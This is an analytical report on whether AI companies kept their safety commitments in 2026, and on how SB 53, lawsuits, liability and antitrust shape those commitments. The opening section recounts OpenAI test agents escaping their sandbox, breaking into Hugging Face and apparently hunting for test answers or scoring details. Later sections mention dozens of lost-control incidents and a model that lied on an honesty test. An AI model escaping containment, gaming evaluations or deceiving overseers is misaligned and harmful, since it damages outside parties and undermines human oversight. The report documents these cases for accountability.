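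In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to the test.

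About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the account of the state's complaint in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face said the agents appeared to be looking for answers to the test, while METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score it.

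SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report any of this. An incident counts only in one of four cases:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

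The first three cases clearly don't fit what is known about the break-in. KQED concludes that the law also excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that is less certain. The exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, a prosecutor would have to prove both deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

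New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped. Any report would also have been exempt from public records requests. California will publish anonymised totals annually from 2027, but nobody outside government will be able to look up a particular company's incidents.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's main business on November 16. He alleges that OpenAI developed advanced models without the "safeguards and monitoring" needed to protect people (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). He called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

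Bonta's complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. He calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. His complaint shows how a general consumer law can make it risky to break even a voluntary promise.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic, Google and Meta have all confirmed that their own models got into outside systems during tests, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI. Their confirmations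 don't answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public, which depends on what OpenAI said and knew.

California wants $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, but the total would depend far more on how a court counts violations than on the size of the per-violation fine. The two defendants would owe $400,000 in total if the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, and $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers (an invented figure).

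The state also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Those profits may be hard to identify because OpenAI lost more than it took in last quarter. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more. It might require better isolation or closer monitoring for years, and OpenAI could not rewrite it to save money, as it could a voluntary framework.

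Pennsylvania joined 15 states in demanding answers about the break-in, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### What liability could add

A fixed fine is the same whether a broken promise causes no damage or a disaster. Under liability law, a company may have to compensate the people it harms, so the bill grows with the damage. The first section's test compared a safeguard's cost, C, with the developer's share, s, of the expected harm. If F is the fine, p the chance of a disaster that the safeguard would prevent, and H the damage that disaster would do, the safeguard makes commercial sense when:

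C < p × (F + sH)

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and prevents a 1% chance of a disaster that would do $20 billion of damage. A $1 million fine after such a disaster adds only $10,000 to the company's expected loss from skipping the safeguard. If the company expects to pay for 60% of the harm, liability adds $120 million, which makes the safeguard worth buying.

In practice, s may be much lower. Victims have to show that the company caused their loss, which is hard if an attacker used several models, and New York's law explicitly lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible. Liability also requires actual harm, so a near miss may cost the company almost nothing even if it exposed a very dangerous weakness.

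Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT, filed in June, includes claims for negligence and strict liability and seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Under strict liability, a company can be liable without having been careless. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Altman as a defendant. An executive who might have to pay personally has a stronger reason to listen to a safety team than one whose company would pay a small fine.

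Liability can also affect how companies write their frameworks. If a company breaks a promise in its framework, a victim's lawyer could use that promise as evidence that the company knew what reasonable care required. This gives companies another reason to promise less. But if a company's safeguards were very weak, the lawyer could use competitors' frameworks as evidence that better safeguards were practical.

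### Amodei's proposals

In November 2026 Amodei proposed federal legislation based on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and government powers to control the pace of the most advanced development. Under the limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block training it considered too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable".

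The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is about four to six times as long as Anthropic's own experimental wait of 14 days. At METR's current estimate of progress, the length of task that AI can complete grows by 46% in 60 days and 77% in 90. A law would make every developer wait, so each would lose far fewer customers to the others than if it waited alone. This is the main economic argument for legislation over voluntary promises.

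Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and says that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. The first is important because a weak federal law that overrode SB 53 could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Compliance costs often favour large companies. If audits and evaluators cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but 10% for one earning $500 million. The export controls Amodei supports, which limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, would also help Anthropic against some of its competitors.

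The objection is weaker against the speed limit, because Anthropic is one of the companies the limit would slow the most, and developers further behind could use the time to catch up. A company trying to write rules for its own benefit would also be unlikely to ask to keep its full liability. But the details of Amodei's proposals could still favour Anthropic, particularly who qualifies as an evaluator and which models count as dangerous. Lawmakers can address this by taking advice from people who don't work for the leading companies.

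### Could companies agree to slow down together?

US antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. A company can decide on its own to delay a model, even if others do the same. But if companies agree to delay, customers may argue that they lost better or cheaper products because their suppliers stopped competing.

Chatbot subscribers made this argument in September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they claim that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will need to show an actual agreement, and executives can say similar things in public without having made one. But even a weak case can make lawyers wary of further meetings.

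Antitrust damages could also be much larger than the fines for breaking a safety framework. Successful private plaintiffs in US antitrust cases can generally recover three times their losses. If 40 million subscribers had each lost $5 (invented figures), the companies would owe $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. A cautious legal department might therefore worry more about agreeing with competitors to keep a safety promise than about breaking the promise.

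The risk depends on what companies agree to. Sharing research on how to detect dangerous requests should be fairly safe, since it doesn't limit what anyone sells. Paying into a common fund for outside evaluators is probably riskier, but still much easier to defend than agreeing on release dates or a limit on model capabilities. But delays are among the most expensive safeguards, so companies would benefit most from sharing the cost of delays.

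Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance would help with technical cooperation, but it might not give companies enough confidence to agree on a long delay. A law that imposed the same delay on all of them would remove the need for an agreement.

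## Have the companies kept their commitments?

xAI committed the clearest breach. It promised not to release models that lied more than half the time on a particular test, and a week later it released one that scored 71.9%. OpenAI probably broke its own framework in February 2026, though it disputes this. Anthropic has met most of the dated goals it set itself, but it weakened several harder promises before they fell due.

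Most of the allegations against other companies come from the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the watchdog's main findings from early 2026.

| Company | Promise | What happened | Who brought it to light | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Apply ASL-3 to any model it could not clear | Activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Kept, with a later gap |
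| Anthropic | Protect model weights from sophisticated insiders | Dropped this about a week before activation | Anthropic | Changed before it fell due |
| OpenAI | Apply misalignment safeguards to certain dangerous models | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without clearly meeting the standard | Midas Project | Probable breach, disputed |
| Google | Evaluate models again after large improvements | Published documentation a week after users apparently got a new model | Midas Project | Late documentation |
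| xAI | Publish a framework by February 2025 | Published a reasonably complete one in August | Midas Project | Late |
| xAI | Hold back models that fail an honesty test | Released one that failed | Midas Project | Breach |
| Anthropic | Meet the goals on its safety roadmap | Met most, postponed one and retired one | Anthropic | Mostly kept |
| Anthropic | Take extra precautions once AI greatly speeds up its research | Finished some, with others planned for January | Anthropic | Partly met, no fixed deadline |

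Cost and competition gave the companies a motive in nearly all these cases, but that doesn't show they acted on it. The plainest admission is about Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Gallagher also quotes Karnofsky as saying the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

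### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic's May 2025 policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was well short of it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Claude Opus 4 was the first model to trigger ASL-3. Anthropic wasn't certain that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the ASL-3 protections, but it applied them anyway, so it kept its main promise.

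Two changes to the policy that spring give some support to Obsolete's headline. On March 31, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The commitment would have required tests for ASL-4 by the time Anthropic had an ASL-3 model. The company explained that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

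Anthropic recorded the dropped commitment in its policy's changelog, which appears at the back of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). But it left the change out of the summary on its website, which describes the update as minor.

Anthropic made the second change on May 14, about a week before it activated ASL-3. Until then, the security standard had excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so in its view they added little to the risk.

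This argument is weaker than it looks, because a single thief could post the weights online and give access to the large number of users Anthropic was worried about. The number of possible thieves affects how likely a theft is, but not how much damage it would do.

The timing suggests that Anthropic could not have met the broader standard when it wanted to release the model. Karnofsky's later account supports this, since he thought it was unrealistic to stop skilled employees with authorised access in the time available. Anthropic officially said that the risk didn't warrant the protection, not that the protection would take too long. Schedule pressure may well have contributed, but neither explanation mentions a competitor.

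Anthropic also had trouble keeping the protections in place. Its biological classifiers and their logging were off for contractors for eleven months. Since October 2024 its policy had allowed it to use access controls and monitoring, instead of the full public safeguards, for internal users and trusted outsiders, but it probably fell short of even that standard. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, and the cause looks like an oversight rather than an attempt to save money.

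### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for hacking ability. Gallagher argues that this rating alone required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without help. The two readings are:

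Midas Project: High hacking ability → safeguards required

OpenAI: High hacking ability and long-range autonomy → safeguards required

OpenAI also says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. On its own reading, then, its duty to apply the safeguards depends on an ability it can't reliably test for. If OpenAI assumes a model lacks this ability until a test proves otherwise, it may never have to apply them.

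OpenAI later took the opposite approach with Astra, acting because it could not rule out the danger. If it had applied the same rule to GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, the safeguards might have been required under either reading.

Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Even if it was, OpenAI wrote it, and courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. The same principle seems fair for a company's public safety promises. The argument that OpenAI breached its commitment is therefore more convincing, although no independent body had the authority to settle the dispute before the release.

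By that spring, OpenAI was monitoring nearly all its internal coding traffic for misalignment, at considerable expense. But the framework was supposed to determine which safeguards a model needed before release, and good internal monitoring doesn't establish whether OpenAI had met that requirement. OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to avoid a delay, but Gallagher offers no direct evidence that this influenced the decision.

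### Google and xAI

On February 12, 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A score 2.7 times as high surely counts as a material increase, even though the test doesn't measure dangerous capabilities.

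When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had also run further safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google published documentation for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model all along.

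If both this inference and Google's second statement are correct, Google did the testing but told people about the model a week late. If it didn't do the additional tests before launch, it broke its framework. Google had promised to evaluate the model, but outsiders can't tell whether it did so before launch because it didn't publish the evaluations at the time. Delaying publication by a week saves very little money, so cost probably doesn't explain the delay. Google may have wanted to launch Deep Think without revealing the new model early, but that is speculation.

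xAI's first failure was simply lateness. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments were supposed to publish their frameworks by February 2025. xAI published a draft that month, but it consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete version took another six months. During that time, outsiders had few specific xAI promises to check.

In its new framework, xAI set an unusually clear rule that it would not deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of model honesty. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding.

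That explanation is poor. Programmers often let coding agents work unsupervised and rely on the agents' own accounts of their work, so honesty matters at least as much as it does in a chatbot. xAI also didn't need expensive new research to keep this promise. It could have delayed the release, improved the model or written an exception into the framework a week earlier. These options would have taken time or attracted criticism, but xAI hasn't said whether either affected its decision.

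A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the 50% limit. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move a score near 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 49% would give little confidence that the model's true rate is below the limit. A more cautious rule would require the score to be below the limit by more than the margin of error.

### Anthropic's lapses and its roadmap

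Anthropic has reported some of its own failures. In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the RSP, Anthropic listed four:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced some of the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy.
- It left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it make several attempts.
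- In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. That seems reasonable for the three-day delay, but the missing techniques are more worrying because leaving them out could make a dangerous model look weaker than it was. Anthropic responded to three of the lapses partly by changing the policy. It extended the testing interval, clarified the wording and dropped the fixed margin. These changes may have been sensible, but they also made the rules easier to follow.

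Anthropic also kept a promise that took some staff time. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold that would have required one.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) allows a more systematic check because it lists goals with target dates and logs every change to them. Anthropic describes the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken them simply because it can't meet them.

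| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start between one and three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two under way by April 2 |
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1 | Finished March 29 |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1 | Counted as met by July 8 |
| Explore how the company would work under extreme security | May 15, moved to September 30 | Mostly met |
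| Build a prototype to verify which model produced an output | September 30 | Met |
| Check training data and alignment systematically | October 1 | Partly met, then retired |
| Outperform the bug bounty at finding jailbreaks | January 1, 2027 | Met October 6, 2026 |

Anthropic postponed the extreme security project by four and a half months so that the same people could work on more basic improvements. This is the best-documented case in which limited resources delayed a commitment. The decision was probably right, given Karnofsky's view that the company had neglected routine security. Anthropic did not miss the original deadline, because it announced the change ten days beforehand.

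When the project finished, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved" the goal. It had built isolated test environments and run work in them to see how much productivity it would lose, but had not focused on physical security. It gave no figure for the lost productivity, which would have been some of the most useful evidence on how much high security slows an AI developer's work.

Anthropic compared its automated red-teaming system with the best human entries on eight bounty questions, with each of three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

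This is a strong result, but the 24 comparisons reuse the same eight questions, so they provide less evidence than 24 separate questions would. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, while the comparison Anthropic describes involved only its biological classifiers. Anthropic both designed and graded the test, and it has promised to publish more details.

Anthropic's weakest result was on alignment. It had planned to check a representative sample of its training data against Claude's Constitution, the document describing how it wants the model to behave. It did so at first, but stopped checking routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It also tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. Eighteen days after the target date, on October 19, it retired the goal while it considered what to do next.

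Stopping a redundant check is reasonable, though a check that finds nothing may be too weak rather than redundant. The reduced testing is harder to justify because Anthropic still considered that work useful. Since then, its roadmap has had no dated alignment goal, apart from a promise to keep the published Constitution up to date. Three weeks later, the company declared that it had met its most serious threshold.

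Anthropic kept every dated promise about its data retention goal but still weakened the safeguard under customer pressure. It finished its internal report on time and announced within the promised six weeks that it would not set a follow-up goal, because a larger project was already under way. That work contributed to the 30-day retention rule in June, which Anthropic then waived for many business customers in September.

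### The threshold Anthropic declared in November

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed this eight days earlier in a revised stock market filing.

Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the main notice of a major safety decision was a paragraph in a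 document for investors.

To show what doubling the pace of AI progress means, Anthropic's policy gives an example in which more computing power and better algorithms each multiply a model's effective scale by three in a normal year, for a combined gain of nine times. At k times the normal pace, the gain is:

gain in one year = 9^k

| Pace compared with normal | Gain in one year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times |
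| 1.3 | 17 times |
| 1.97 | 76 times |
| 2 | 81 times |
| 3 | 729 times |

METR calculated a pace of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private August report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's own estimate as about double the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. The estimate is too uncertain to show exactly when Anthropic crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not done so by July 15.

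Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* on November 6 that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. Anthropic made its declaration four days later, based on a forecast. Its policy allows this, and doing so was more cautious than waiting for proof.

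Anthropic was less open in August. It told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". It also thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

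The public statement therefore fairly described Anthropic's best guess but hid how close the call was. In its policy, Anthropic says it intends its Risk Reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", and this part of the report did not meet that standard. METR could point out the problem only because it had seen both versions.

Competition reduced what the public could check, because Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic later used to support its declaration. Keeping those forecasts from competitors may be good for safety, but it means the public has to trust the declaration without being able to check it.

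Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to five kinds of work.

| Duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Complete ambitious security research | Two projects broadly finished, with physical security left out |
| Log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats | Target date of January 1, 2027 |
| Assess models' alignment systematically | Under way, but with less adversarial testing than planned |
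| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty participants | Met for biological weapons |
| Report on all this, with outside review | Next Risk Report due by February 2027 |

Anthropic has therefore not completed all the duties, but the policy sets no deadline for completing them after a declaration. In the roadmap, Anthropic expected to finish most of this work before its AI could dramatically speed up research, which it thought might happen as soon as early 2027. Its AI reached the threshold slightly earlier than planned. Anthropic could take several more months over the remaining work without clearly breaking its policy, which makes it harder to hold to account than if it had missed a deadline.

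The logging goal looks the hardest to meet, because keeping complete records of all critical development would go far beyond even Anthropic's recently extended monitoring of its internal agents.

Outside critics objected more to the research itself than to any failure to meet obligations. Techkoll reports that the Future of Life Institute published a statement on November 18 condemning Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that such research was the company's competitive advantage. The filing supports his claim about what investors were told. The two messages are in serious tension, but Anthropic never committed to avoiding this kind of research, so pursuing it didn't break a promise.

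### What a list of examples can prove

Gallagher concludes that companies seem to set aside safety commitments when they conflict with releasing a model. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Both can cite real cases, but they choose which ones to mention.

Suppose one company faces 50 costly safety decisions and makes 45 of them well, while another makes only 10 well. A critic could list five bad decisions by either company, and either chief executive could list five good ones. The lists would look the same even though one company had behaved far better.

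Such lists can still disprove sweeping claims. xAI's honesty limit shows that companies don't always follow their frameworks. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so companies do sometimes put safety ahead of a launch date, at least when the faults would also bother customers. These examples don't show how often companies make the right choice.

Individual examples can also support more than one interpretation. Amodei can point to the strict biology classifiers, which probably lost Anthropic some customers, but they also let it start selling Fable 5 to everyone else sooner.

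Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that companies would easily discard policies like Anthropic's once they became inconvenient. Because this was a prediction, it is stronger evidence than an example chosen afterwards. Anthropic removed its pause commitment 19 months later and described competitive pressure much like what Hermle and Leicht had expected. They were less clearly right about safeguards in general, since Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections.

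Lists of failures also tend to make more open companies look worse. The blogger thezvi thought moderately better of Anthropic after its August report, because the company had disclosed so many problems it could have kept to itself. He added that this assumed it wasn't leaving out the worst ones. Gallagher's main examples come from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon may be absent because they kept their promises, or because they published too little for anyone to catch them breaking one.

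A company can also improve its record by promising less. Gallagher says the compliance framework Anthropic published just before California's law took effect defines levels of risk but attaches no binding protections to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. xAI's 50% limit was better in one respect, because anyone could see when the company broke it.

Anthropic's roadmap avoids part of the selection problem because the company published its goals before it knew which ones it would meet. Anthropic fully or mostly met six of the seven goals in the table, a respectable record even though it graded itself. But few of those goals could have delayed a product, so the record is better evidence that Anthropic finishes the safety work it plans than that it would give up a valuable release to keep a promise.
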